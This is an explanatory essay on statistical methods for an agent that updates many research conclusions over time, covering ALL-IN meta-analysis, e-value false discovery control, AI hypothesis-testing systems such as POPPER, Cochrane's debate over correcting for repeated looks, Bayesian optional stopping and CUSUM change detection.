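ALL-IN meta-analysis (Anytime Live and Leading INterim) applies the same idea to reviews. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which reviewers pool the studies as usual but draw an interval of about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of two. The interval is even wider when there is very little data, which discourages strong early conclusions. Reviewers have to choose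 the error level and guess the smallest effect that would matter, but they don't need a stopping rule or a maximum sample size.

The first application tested whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine protected healthcare workers against Covid-19. Across seven trials, the pooled infection rate was 2% lower with the vaccine (a ratio of 0.98). The ALL-IN interval was 0.76 to 1.27, compared with about 0.83 to 1.16 for an ordinary interval. By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, the collaboration had concluded that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. It could do so that early because two of the trials happened to coincide with waves of infection in South Africa and the Netherlands. Nobody could have planned the total number of infections in advance, since it depended on seasons, lockdowns and the arrival of other vaccines.

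The wider interval's guarantee also holds for decisions that reviewers don't control. Five of the seven trials stopped recruiting early, possibly because the vaccine looked disappointing. The guarantee holds whether or not that was the reason, and even if earlier results influenced which trials took place.

ter Schure and colleagues call the method inefficient when there is a maximum sample size or a stopping rule that the reviewers control. Their example is a planned meta-analysis of tecovirimat for mpox. Five trials started independently under a shared protocol, the outbreak then subsided, and further trials became unlikely. Ordinary intervals are valid there because earlier results didn't shape the set of trials and there is nothing to update. An agent could switch to ordinary intervals for closed questions like this, but only if it decides that a question is closed without looking at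 the results.

Sources disagree somewhat about how many more participants these thresholds require in other settings. ter Schure and colleagues write that the average number doesn't need to be much larger, because some conclusions arrive much earlier. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the loss of power, which may require studies to recruit more people. They add that the approach needs complex infrastructure and that researchers have fully implemented it only once.

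Both views of the sample size can be right, since a method can need a similar sample on average but a much larger one in the worst case. The infrastructure objection applies mainly to the full version of ALL-IN, in which ongoing trials continuously share patient data. An agent working from published results needs only the wider interval. Some methodologists reject any correction for repeated looks in reviews, but that dispute isn't specific to ALL-IN.

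A more serious limitation is that the BCG interval assumes one common effect across the trials. ter Schure and Grünwald acknowledge that when effects differ a lot, reviewers need many trials to estimate the variation. So replacing planned boundaries with e-values doesn't solve the problem Higgins and colleagues found when a few studies conflict.

### Many conclusions at once

An agent that follows 1,000 conclusions could run a separate e-process for each and announce a change when that e-process reaches 20. If 980 of the conclusions haven't changed, the expected number of false alarms is at most 49, however long the agent continues, but they could still outnumber the 20 real changes.

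The false discovery rate is the expected share of announcements that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no announcements. The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022, keeps this rate below a chosen level α. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule. The agent ranks its K e-values from largest to smallest and compares the one at rank k with a threshold of K/(αk). It finds the lowest-ranked e-value that reaches its threshold and announces that change and every change ranked above it.

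Here is an example with five conclusions and α = 5%:

| Rank | E-value | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | no |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | no |

The agent announces the top four changes, including the one at rank 3, even though it fell below its own threshold. If the e-value of 26 had been the largest of the five, it would have needed to reach 100. The threshold is lower when there are many strong results because one false alarm is a smaller share of four announcements than of one.

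With 1,000 conclusions, the thresholds are much higher. For 20 changes to pass together, each needs an e-value of 1,000. For a conclusion like the hospital one, with a true rate of 60%, that takes about 343 pairs instead of 149.

The guarantee holds no matter how the e-values depend on one another, which is useful when many conclusions rest on the same studies. It holds only on average, so false announcements can come in clusters.

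An announcement can also lose its support without any new evidence about its conclusion. In the table, if the e-value at rank 4 slipped from 26 to 24, neither rank 4 nor rank 3 would pass, even though the evidence for the conclusion at rank 3 had not changed. Lin and colleagues avoid this by collecting no more data on a hypothesis once the procedure has rejected it, so they never have to withdraw a discovery. An agent meant to keep reading after an announcement could instead keep the e-value from that day in the list and track later evidence separately.

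The e-BH procedure compares all the questions together, but new questions may keep arriving. Online methods can be applied to each question as it arrives, however many follow. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) uses one called e-LOND, which gives question t a share γₜ of the error budget α, where the shares add up to at most 1. The threshold is 1/(α γₜ (R + 1)), where R is the number of announcements so far.

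Suppose α = 5% and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)). The first question then needs an e-value of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if there have been no announcements, but 550 if there have been three. Later questions therefore need stronger evidence just because they came later. The share of real improvements found also depends heavily on the rule. Guo tested four rules on the same stream of 500 candidates, of which 5% were real improvements. e-LOND found 62% of the real ones and a newer rule, e-LORD, found 89%. Both had false discovery rates below 0.1%.

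### AI research systems that use these tools

POPPER is an agent system that tests hypotheses such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works:

- A language-model agent proposes a test that should find nothing if the main hypothesis is false. It sees descriptions of the available datasets but not the data.
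- A second model checks that the test is relevant.
- Another agent writes and runs the code, which produces a p-value.
- The system converts the p-value p into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
- It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, which was 10 in the experiments, and gives up after three or five tests.

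In the ZAP70 example, the first p-value was 1.0, which reduced the score to 0.5. The second was 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no result, and the fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, raised the score to 30.78. These scores are consistent with κ = 0.5 and with counting the failed test as a p-value of 1. The conversion is conservative, since p = 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. The agent would need p = 0.0025 to reach 10 in a single test.

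To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. With a target error rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks, and it accepted 64%, 58% and 59% of the true ones. When they replaced the e-values with Fisher's method for combining p-values, the error rates rose to 31%, 26% and 17%. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians performed about as well as POPPER on one benchmark but took almost ten times as long, although a comparison with so few people could easily miss a real difference in accuracy.

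Removing the relevance checker raised the error rates to 13%, 34% and 30%. The statistics are valid only if each smaller test follows from the main hypothesis, and e-values can't show whether it does. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, error rates were 23% and 78% on two of the benchmarks. Current models are much more capable, but the guarantee still depends on valid p-values. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36%.

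In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When a language model judged which patterns were real, 40% to nearly 100% of the patterns it reported were false. The Google DeepMind team then spent half of the queries finding candidate patterns and the other half testing them on new data, and applied e-BH to the results. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, though it was higher on some tasks. It also produced 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries.

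Part of that loss arises because e-BH needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses in advance, and a high limit raises every threshold. The team's method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tested. To keep this from biasing the results, the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a rough category for the evidence so far. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with a guarantee, although its guarantee had about a 3% chance of not applying to a given run. These tasks had no answer key, so Madras and colleagues estimated the error rates by trying to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries.

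Guo's system addresses a different risk, that one mistaken choice will affect everything that follows. This can happen when an automated search repeatedly modifies an AI model and keeps each new version that seems better. It could also happen to a research agent that uses its published conclusions as premises for new ones. Guo's system finalizes each new version before using the test data and tests it in every environment that matters. It then compares the smallest resulting e-value with the e-LOND threshold.

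In 5,000 simulated searches of 20 steps each, every version the system adopted improved on the old one in both environments. Using e-LOND with only one of the two environments gave a false discovery rate of 62%, because it tested only for improvement in that environment. But the full system adopted only 20–25% of the real improvements, compared with 46% for the one-environment version. Guo also tried a valid e-value test with no correction for the number of candidates. When none of the candidates was a real improvement, the search had a 99.9% chance of adopting at least one by the 500th.

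### What the guarantees do not cover

None of these methods can correct for biased studies. Suppose the treatment does nothing, but doctors know who received it and send those patients home slightly sooner, so they leave first in 60% of pairs. The agent will announce a benefit after about 149 pairs, just as it would for a treatment that works. The rate does differ from 50%, but because of the doctors' decisions rather than the treatment. POPPER's error rates don't measure this risk because shuffling the data removes such biases along with the real effects.

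Publication bias is a problem even for ALL-IN. If the first 50 pairs in the hospital example had gone unpublished, the agent would have €13.85 instead of €7.49.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one is still fair given everything that came before it. If two papers report the same 100 pairs and the agent treats them as separate studies, it will multiply €7.49 by itself and get €56, which is enough for a false announcement. Guo simulated a similar mistake using groups of closely related observations. When every observation counted as new evidence, the test crossed the threshold 73% of the time even though there was no real improvement. Counting each group as one observation reduced this to 1.3%. If an agent can't tell whether two sources are independent, it can average their e-values instead, which is valid however the sources are related. In the example of the two papers, the average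 would be €7.49.

The agent also has to choose its hypothesis before it sees the data that test it. In another of Guo's simulations, choosing the best of 64 candidates and testing it on the same data raised the rate of false crossings from 0.05% to 3.8%. Testing the chosen candidate on new data instead brought the rate back to 0.06%. The 3.8% stayed below the 5% limit only because this test was very conservative to begin with. If the hospital agent searched 20 subgroups for the one with the strongest benefit, it could test that subgroup on new patients or raise its threshold from 20 to 400.

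Finally, a long period without an effect makes a later change slower to detect. If the treatment does nothing for the first 200 pairs, the agent will typically have less than two cents left. If a new discharge policy then raises the true rate to 60%, reaching €20 will take about 350 more pairs instead of 149, unless the agent uses a method designed for change points, such as CUSUM or an e-detector.

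## Whether repeated looks need correcting at all

Cochrane advises most of its reviewers not to use sequential methods. In 2018, it asked a panel of statisticians chaired by Christopher Schmid whether reviews should correct for repeated meta-analyses. Schmid and Chandler report in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* that the panel advised against such corrections in most circumstances. The panel thought reviewers should not use these methods for a review's main analysis or main conclusions.

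That is still Cochrane's position. Its Handbook gained a chapter on living reviews in November 2026, but the statistical advice on accumulating evidence, including in living reviews, is in another chapter, updated the same month. That chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), repeats the panel's recommendation almost word for word. Two of the chapter's editors, Higgins and Simmonds, helped develop one of the methods it discourages, so unfamiliarity does not explain the advice.

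### The case against correction

The panel argues that a review should give the best summary of the evidence to date, and that its readers should not have to care about earlier versions or plans for later ones. Suppose two hospital agents have data on the same 100 pairs of patients, in which the treated patient left hospital first 62 times. The first agent has looked once and uses an uncorrected test, which requires 61, so it announces a benefit. The second has looked every month and uses Pocock's boundary for ten looks, which requires 63, so it does not. A doctor with a patient to treat that day could fairly ask why the number of looks should matter. The correction can also be stricter than necessary, because an agent that allows for ten looks must meet the ten-look threshold even if no new studies appear after the second.

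The panel also wants reviewers to estimate effects and stop sorting them into "significant" and "non-significant". If the hospital agent publishes an estimate of 60% with its interval, the clerk's correction shifts the estimate and interval by about a point, and no verdict changes. Higgins had made this argument to the committee that later set up the panel. According to Cochrane's *Review of approaches to cumulative meta-analyses for systematic reviews* (2017), he suggested abandoning significance tests instead of inventing methods to repair the errors they cause.

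Sequential methods come from clinical trials, and the panel doubts that reviews are comparable to trials. A trial's monitoring board decides whether to recruit more patients, usually based on one main outcome, and its decision binds everyone involved. A reviewer can't decide which trials other people run or when they report. Because studies arrive erratically, the reviewer can't plan the interim analyses that a stopping rule needs.

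A review also serves many people who make different decisions. A patient may care most about side effects and a health ministry about cost, and new trials can remain informative about one outcome after another is settled. A boundary for a single outcome can't account for these differences. The panel thinks formal decision analysis, which combines estimated effects with the costs and benefits of each outcome, is more useful than declaring significance, whether or not the test is corrected for repeated looks.

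Finally, the panel considers sequential methods unreliable when studies differ in their true effects, as they often do. Deeks and colleagues explain that nobody can foresee how much the effects in future studies will vary.

Instead of a correction, the panel recommends caution when there is little evidence. Reviewers should stop updating an outcome only when the result is convincing and neither new data nor changes in clinical practice are likely to overturn it.

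### Why an announcement is different

An agent that only maintained a page of estimates could follow this advice fully. But an agent that makes announcements must decide at each look whether to send one, and a rule such as "announce a benefit when the whole interval is above 50%" is a significance test. The announcement also can't be considered alone, because it reports that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

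The advice to be cautious has a similar problem. A human team can discuss whether eleven small trials are enough, but an agent that acts without supervision needs a rule or at least a consistent habit. Either will produce false alarms at some rate, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

Jørn Wetterslev and Christian Gluud, who developed trial sequential analysis, had answered several of these arguments before the panel met. In exchanges that Cochrane summarised in 2017, they and their colleagues argued that people do use significance to decide whether to keep updating a review, whatever the guidance recommends. They regard most meta-analyses as interim analyses because they contain less evidence than a single well-designed trial would need. They think an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow at that stage and may exclude "no effect" by chance.

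That reply is persuasive about intervals. An agent that reports intervals instead of p-values stops using the word "significant", but it still looks at the data repeatedly. If the hospital agent measured something continuous and published an ordinary 95% interval at each of ten looks, at least one interval would miss the true value about 19% of the time. ter Schure and colleagues point out that a later interval can fail to overlap an earlier one, in which case at least one must be wrong.

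Deeks and colleagues acknowledge that sequential methods can produce a set of intervals with 95% confidence that all of them are correct, but they consider this too technical to help someone interpret a particular update. That seems right for a doctor who reads the page once, but not for a subscriber who receives every announcement for five years, because an error in any of them could change what the subscriber does.

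The reviewer's lack of control is a reason to reject methods that need a timetable or a planned total, which were the main candidates in 2018. Anytime-valid methods need neither, and ter Schure and colleagues now give that lack of control as the main reason to use them outside a pandemic, because they remain valid despite accumulation bias. This bias can make an effect look too small as well as too large. If two trials agree, researchers may see no need for a third or for a meta-analysis. If one finds a real benefit and the other misses it, they are more likely to run another trial and pool all three. The pooled result then tends to be too low because it includes the trial that missed the benefit.

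The committee did know of one method without a planned total, which Hu and colleagues had proposed in 2007. It penalises each result using the law of the iterated logarithm. But Simmonds evaluated methods that control only false positives and judged them too conservative, and that objection still partly applies to e-values. In the Handbook's chapter on prospective reviews, Seidler and colleagues now accept that e-values allow continuous monitoring without inflating type I error. They refer readers to Deeks and colleagues for the statistics of repeated analysis, but that section doesn't mention e-values.

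The point about many decision-makers holds in part. Whoever runs the agent makes one decision, whether to send the announcement, and can set an error limit for it. But readers have different stakes. If the agent publishes its e-value, a cautious hospital can wait for 100 while others act at 20, and each keeps the guarantee for its own threshold. This doesn't help a reader who cares about an outcome the agent isn't testing.

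Neither e-values nor the older boundaries reduce the problem of differences between studies. At the 2017 meeting, one committee member advised against using sequential methods with fewer than five studies unless reviewers had outside information about how much the effects vary. But ordinary meta-analysis also performs badly with few studies, so a shortage of studies is a reason to delay an announcement rather than to drop the correction.

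Deeks and colleagues allow two exceptions in the Handbook. Sequential methods can be the main analysis when researchers plan a series of trials together. They can also be a secondary analysis in any review, including a living one, if the protocol sets out the plan and justifies its assumptions. An agent could therefore compromise by publishing the ordinary estimate and interval on its page and using an anytime-valid threshold only to decide when to announce a change. The interval and the threshold would sometimes appear to conflict. At 61 or 62 successes in 100 pairs, the ordinary interval excludes 50%, but the betting agent still has less than the €20 it needs to announce one. The page would then need to explain why no announcement had gone out.

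Another option is to look less often. Seidler and colleagues describe the Framework for Adaptive Meta-analysis, in which reviewers contact trial teams while the trials are running, predict when there will be enough results for a reliable answer, and fix the date of the analysis before anyone knows the results. A single analysis timed this way needs no correction for repeated looks. It can still mislead if the trials that report first stopped early because the treatment looked good.

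### False positives in real reviews

The theoretical error rates assume a treatment with no effect and evenly spaced looks, but real meta-analyses also sometimes reach significance and then lose it. In 2009, Kristian Thorlund and colleagues took 33 meta-analyses that were large enough to detect a 15% reduction in risk. For each one, they added the trials in order and tested for significance after every addition. Twelve of the 33 ended without a significant result, but three of those twelve had been significant earlier. Trial sequential boundaries would have prevented all three false positives.

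The replay also showed that six of the 21 meta-analyses that ended with a significant result had given a seriously inaccurate estimate of the effect size when they first became significant, but none did when the boundaries were applied.

Three out of twelve is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Georgina Imberger, Thorlund, Gluud and Wetterslev published a larger study in 2016. They screened 4,736 Cochrane reviews to find 100 meta-analyses that were large enough and had ended without a significant result. Seven of the 100 had been significant at some earlier point (7%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 14%). Those seven produced 14 false positives, since some crossed the significance threshold more than once, and trial sequential analysis prevented 13 of them.

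For comparison, if an agent tests useless treatments ten times each at the 5% level, about 15% of those that end without a significant result will have been significant earlier. The two observed rates fall on either side of that figure, though the number of trials varied between meta-analyses.

Both studies treat the final result as the truth, which is reasonable for large meta-analyses but not certain. They also miss an important kind of error, in which a result becomes significant by chance, researchers lose interest, and the meta-analysis never grows large enough to enter either sample. Imberger and colleagues found some sign of this. Cochrane reviewers were 1.67 times as likely to update a meta-analysis without a significant result as one with a significant result, though the confidence interval included no difference. The developers of trial sequential analysis took part in both studies,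 so an independent replication would be valuable.

In *Statistical methods for reliably updating meta-analyses*, Simmonds applied ordinary and sequential methods to recently updated Cochrane reviews and to simulated data. The project found that trial sequential analysis and the method of Higgins and colleagues controlled errors about equally well, except when a few trials differed widely. The committee's notes from 2017 add that many significant results in Cochrane reviews rest on too little evidence. In *Statistical methods for updating meta-analyses*, Simmonds illustrates the consequence with captions for successive stages of one meta-analysis. The captions start with "It works!" and end with "It's a failure!", with "OK, maybe not" appearing twice in between.

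These figures make the panel's advice seem fairly safe for a human team that updates its review once or twice. It is riskier for an agent that maintains 1,000 conclusions. If 980 of them are unchanged and 7% of those cross the threshold at some point, the agent will raise about 69 false alarms and report at most 20 real changes.

### Why belief need not depend on the stopping rule

The panel's wish for evidence that stands on its own fits most naturally with Bayesian statistics. Before seeing the data, a Bayesian assigns each possible answer a probability, called the prior. Each answer then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the data. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, directly express belief in each answer, and decision analysis can combine them with the consequences of each choice.

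Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to this calculation. Suppose one hospital agent planned to collect exactly 100 pairs, another stopped at 100 because the results looked good, and both saw 60 successes. The second agent based its decision on results it already had. Given those results, it was equally likely to stop whether the true rate was 50% or 60%, so its stopping gives no further information about the rate. The data favour 60% over 50% by a ratio of 7.49 for both agents. A p-value does depend on the stopping rule, because it also counts results that the agent might have seen but didn't, and the rule determines what those are.

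If the agent's prior is right, its posterior will be right no matter when it stops collecting data. Jeffrey Rouder argued this using simulations in his 2014 paper *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians*. He drew the true state of the world from the prior, generated data and stopped when the evidence looked strong. Claims assigned a 95% probability were still true about 95% of the time.

Some Bayesian agents also have a guaranteed limit on their chance of a false alarm. Suppose an agent begins with a 50% belief that the treatment does nothing and a 50% belief that the true rate is 60%. Its belief in "no effect" falls to 5% when the data are 19 times as likely under a 60% rate as under no effect. That ratio equals the money the betting agent would have, so Ville's inequality applies. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%,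 however often the agent looks. The same limit holds if the agent spreads its other 50% over many possible rates, provided it chooses the spread in advance.

So this Bayesian and the user of e-values would announce at almost the same moment, one at 19 and the other at 20. The difference is that the Bayesian's limit changes with the prior:

| Prior belief in "no effect" | Ratio needed to reduce it to 5% | Greatest chance of ever reaching that ratio if there is no effect |
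|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 21% |
| 50% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 76 | 1.3% |
| 98% | 931 | 0.1% |

The starting odds matter for an agent with 1,000 conclusions, of which 20 have really changed. If it starts from even odds on each, up to 52 of the 980 unchanged ones could trigger an announcement. False alarms would then outnumber the real changes by more than two to one, even though the agent was at least 95% sure of every announcement. If it starts from the true base rate, it should expect at most about one false alarm, but it will take longer to announce real changes. With a true rate of 60%, it needs about 340 pairs on average to reach the required ratio of 931, compared with about 146 to reach the ratio of 19 required from even odds.

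### When the prior is a convenience

The guarantee requires an agent that gives some weight to the possibility that the treatment does exactly nothing. The belief of 98% in the original hospital example came from a prior without any such weight. Different priors produce very different beliefs from the same 60 successes in 100 pairs:

| Prior | Belief that the treatment helps |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 98% |
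| Half on "no effect", half on a rate of exactly 60% | 88% |
| Half on "no effect", half spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 64% |

The last prior gives the lowest figure because it puts much of its weight on rates such as 90%, which fit the data very badly. The first prior gives the highest figure and doesn't protect against repeated looks. It assigns no meaningful probability to a rate of exactly 50%, so the agent's belief closely follows the ordinary p-value. If the treatment does nothing and the agent never stops looking, that belief will eventually pass 98%, 99% and any other level short of certainty.

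Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald based their objection on this kind of dependence. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021), they varied Rouder's simulations. His result holds on average over effects drawn from the prior, but it can fail for a particular effect, or when the analyst picked the prior because it was standard or easy to compute. They found the most serious problems with default priors that depend on the study's design, since changing the sampling plan can then change the prior, and the stopping rule can affect a calculation that was supposed to ignore it.

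The objection applies to common practice, though not to a Bayesian who really believes the prior. Deeks and colleagues write that most Bayesian meta-analyses use priors for the treatment effect that carry little or no information, because many people find it controversial to mix trial data with opinion. Ter Schure and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods suit accumulating evidence in theory, but they cite de Heide and Grünwald to warn that priors chosen for convenience do not guarantee interval coverage or Bayesian error control.

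An agent with a long record can base its prior on how often its past conclusions of a similar kind turned out to need changing, which is better than choosing a prior for convenience. Statisticians have similarly used thousands of past Cochrane meta-analyses to build priors for the variation between studies. Deeks and colleagues consider such priors especially useful when a review has fewer than five or ten studies, and they also recommend repeating the analysis with other priors. If "works" holds under one reasonable prior and fails under another, as it would at 60 out of 100, an announcement would mostly reflect the choice of prior.

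### Testing whether beliefs move too much

Whatever prior an agent uses, its record of past beliefs can show whether it reacts too strongly to news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) gives a test for this that compares how far a belief has moved with how much uncertainty has fallen.

Let p be the agent's probability that a statement is true. The total movement is the sum of the squared changes in p from one look to the next. The uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If the agent updates p rationally, the expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

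A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change in belief, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. The average of tomorrow's belief, q, is therefore today's belief, p. If we measure movement as the squared change, (q − p)², its average is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q², which is the same amount because q averages p. Summed over all the looks, expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A belief that starts at 50% has only 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, so its expected total movement is at most 0.25.

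Now suppose the hospital agent starts at 50%, goes to 70% in the first month and then alternates between 30% and 70%. The first move adds 0.04 to the total and each later swing adds 0.16. The total is 0.20 after two months, 0.36 after three, which is already above 0.25, and 1.48 after ten. Yet the remaining uncertainty is 0.21 at either 30% or 70%, only 0.04 lower than at the start.

The limit of 0.25 applies to the average, so one record above it proves little. Evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. A rational belief at 70% has up to a 3 in 7 chance of later falling to 30%, and one at 30% has up to the same chance of rising to 70%. A rational agent can therefore make two full swings up to 18% of the time. Nine in a row would be much stronger evidence of irrationality, since a rational agent has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of making them, but few conclusions will produce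 such an extreme record.

Averaging over many conclusions makes much smaller excesses detectable. For example, a belief might start at 50% and move up or down by ten points at each look, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 25 looks on average, and each look adds 0.01, so the expected total is 0.25. The standard deviation for a single record is 0.20, so a total of 0.45 would be unremarkable. But the average of 400 independent records has a standard error of only 0.01. An average of 0.30 would therefore be five standard errors too high, which chance would be very unlikely to produce.

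Double counting is one fault the test can detect. Suppose an agent starting at 50% receives two independent signals, each right 70% of the time. A second agent counts each signal twice.

| | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each signal once | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Counts each signal twice | 0.178 | 0.127 |

The second agent becomes too confident after the first signal and then has to retreat further when the next one disagrees. The test would not detect this after the first signal alone, because any single move away from 50% reduces uncertainty by exactly as much as it adds movement. Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty only when beliefs reverse, so the agent needs to keep a history of its probabilities, not just its verdicts.

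Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the beliefs of individual forecasters, an algorithm and betting markets. Applying it to a research agent requires a statement whose truth doesn't change over time, such as "the treatment shortened stays among patients admitted in 2025". The answer to "does the treatment work now?" could change several times, and a rational belief about it could keep moving indefinitely. The records for conclusions that share studies also aren't independent, so 400 of them may contain only as much information as a much smaller number of independent records.

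Excess movement may occur because the agent overreacts to new studies or because it gives different answers when it rereads the same ones, and the test can't show which. A poor agent can also pass the test. An agent that ignored all evidence and reported 50% every month would get a perfect score, because its estimate would never move and its uncertainty would never fall.

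## Detecting that the facts themselves have moved

The thresholds in the previous sections assume that the treatment either works or doesn't, and that this stays the same while the agent learns which is true. The second assumption fails after a change point, but earlier data can mask the change for a long time.

### How pooling hides a change

Suppose the treatment does nothing for five years, and the treated patient leaves first in half of the 600 pairs. A new discharge policy then makes the treatment effective, and the true rate jumps to 66%. An agent that tests all its data together will typically need about 17 more months to reach even the uncorrected 5% cut-off. An agent with none of the earlier data would need about four months. If the treatment had done nothing for ten years instead of five, the delay would be almost two years. When the pooled result becomes significant, the pooled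 estimate is still below 54%.

The opposite change is much harder to detect. If the true rate was 66% for five years and the treatment then stopped working, the pooled result would typically stay significant for another 73 years.

One remedy is to forget old data at a fixed pace. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an average that gives the newest result a weight of 20% and shrinks every earlier weight by a fifth each time a new result arrives. But this average never becomes more precise than a plain average of nine months of data, even if nothing changes for decades. Ideally, the agent would discard old data only when it sees signs of a change.

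### Page's running sum

In 1954, E. S. Page published a method for detecting such changes when inspecting factory output. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up recent deviations from the expected result and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative.

To use it, the hospital agent first puts each month's result on a standard scale. If the treatment does nothing, the treated patient leaves first in 5 of the 10 new pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The agent subtracts 5 from the month's count and divides by 1.58 to get the standardised result y. A shift of one standard deviation then means a move from 50% to about 66%, as in the example above. Each month, the agent calculates

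new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, watches for a decline. Together they make a two-sided CUSUM.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula needs both k and the reset. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero over time even if nothing changes. Subtracting the reference value k pulls the sum down unless results are running well above normal. The reset discards evidence that results used to be normal, because that evidence doesn't show whether they have changed since. The best k is half the shift the agent wants to detect, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

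Here are ten months that follow five quiet years, with the upward sum starting from zero:

| Month | Treated patient left first, of 10 | Standardised result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.90 | 3.19 |
| 9 | 7 | 1.26 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.26 | 4.72 |

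With a threshold of 4, the agent raises an alarm in month 10. If it had pooled the pairs from these months with the 600 earlier ones, the total would be 363 out of 700, or 52%, with a p-value of about 0.34.

The sum also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in month 3, so the change probably came in month 4. From then on, the treated patient left first in 48 of 70 pairs, or 69%. The true rate is probably a little lower, because estimates made at the moment of an alarm tend to be too high.

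The CUSUM is closely related to the betting agent from the section on evidence thresholds. For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed results, y − 0.5 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the sum is the logarithm of the agent's money. Resetting the sum to zero tops the money back up to €1. Unlike the earlier agent, an agent using a CUSUM therefore never has to win back what it lost during a long quiet period.

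### How long until an alarm

A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so it makes little sense to limit the chance of ever raising one to 5%. Statisticians instead use the average run length, the average number of looks until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

The table compares two-sided CUSUMs with k = 0.5 against Walter Shewhart's older chart, which raises an alarm only when a single result is more than three standard deviations from normal. The figures for threshold 4 come from a 1982 paper by Lucas and Crosier, as reproduced on RDocumentation's *xcusum.arl* page. The rest come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

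| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, threshold 4 | CUSUM, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With monthly checks, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 14 years and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about eight months. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 39 years but takes about two months longer to detect the shift. These are averages, so with a threshold of 4 there is still roughly a 30% chance of a false alarm within the first five years.

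That small extra delay is typical. After the shift, the sum climbs by about 0.5 a month (an average result of 1, minus k), so raising the threshold by one adds two months. Before the shift, the sum drifts down by 0.5 a month and can reach the threshold only by chance. Reaching a threshold of 4 is then like turning €1 into €55 through fair bets, and reaching 5 is like turning it into €148. The second is about 2.7 times less likely, so false alarms become rarer by about the same factor. The time between false alarms therefore grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

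This matters most for an agent with many conclusions. If it runs 1,000 of these charts at threshold 4, it should expect about six false alarms a month. An approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, suggests that a threshold of about 8.2 would cut this to one a year across all 1,000 charts. That is some 70 times fewer false alarms, but the average delay would double to about 17 months.

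Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones. The detection delay is roughly ln(γ)/I, where γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the average growth in the log-likelihood ratio per look after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay.

### Lorden's worst case and Shiryaev's prior

The delay also depends on when the change comes. An agent whose sum is already at 3 by chance will react quickly to a change that month. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that no method with a given average time between false alarms can have the shortest delay for every moment of change. One therefore has to decide which delay to minimise.

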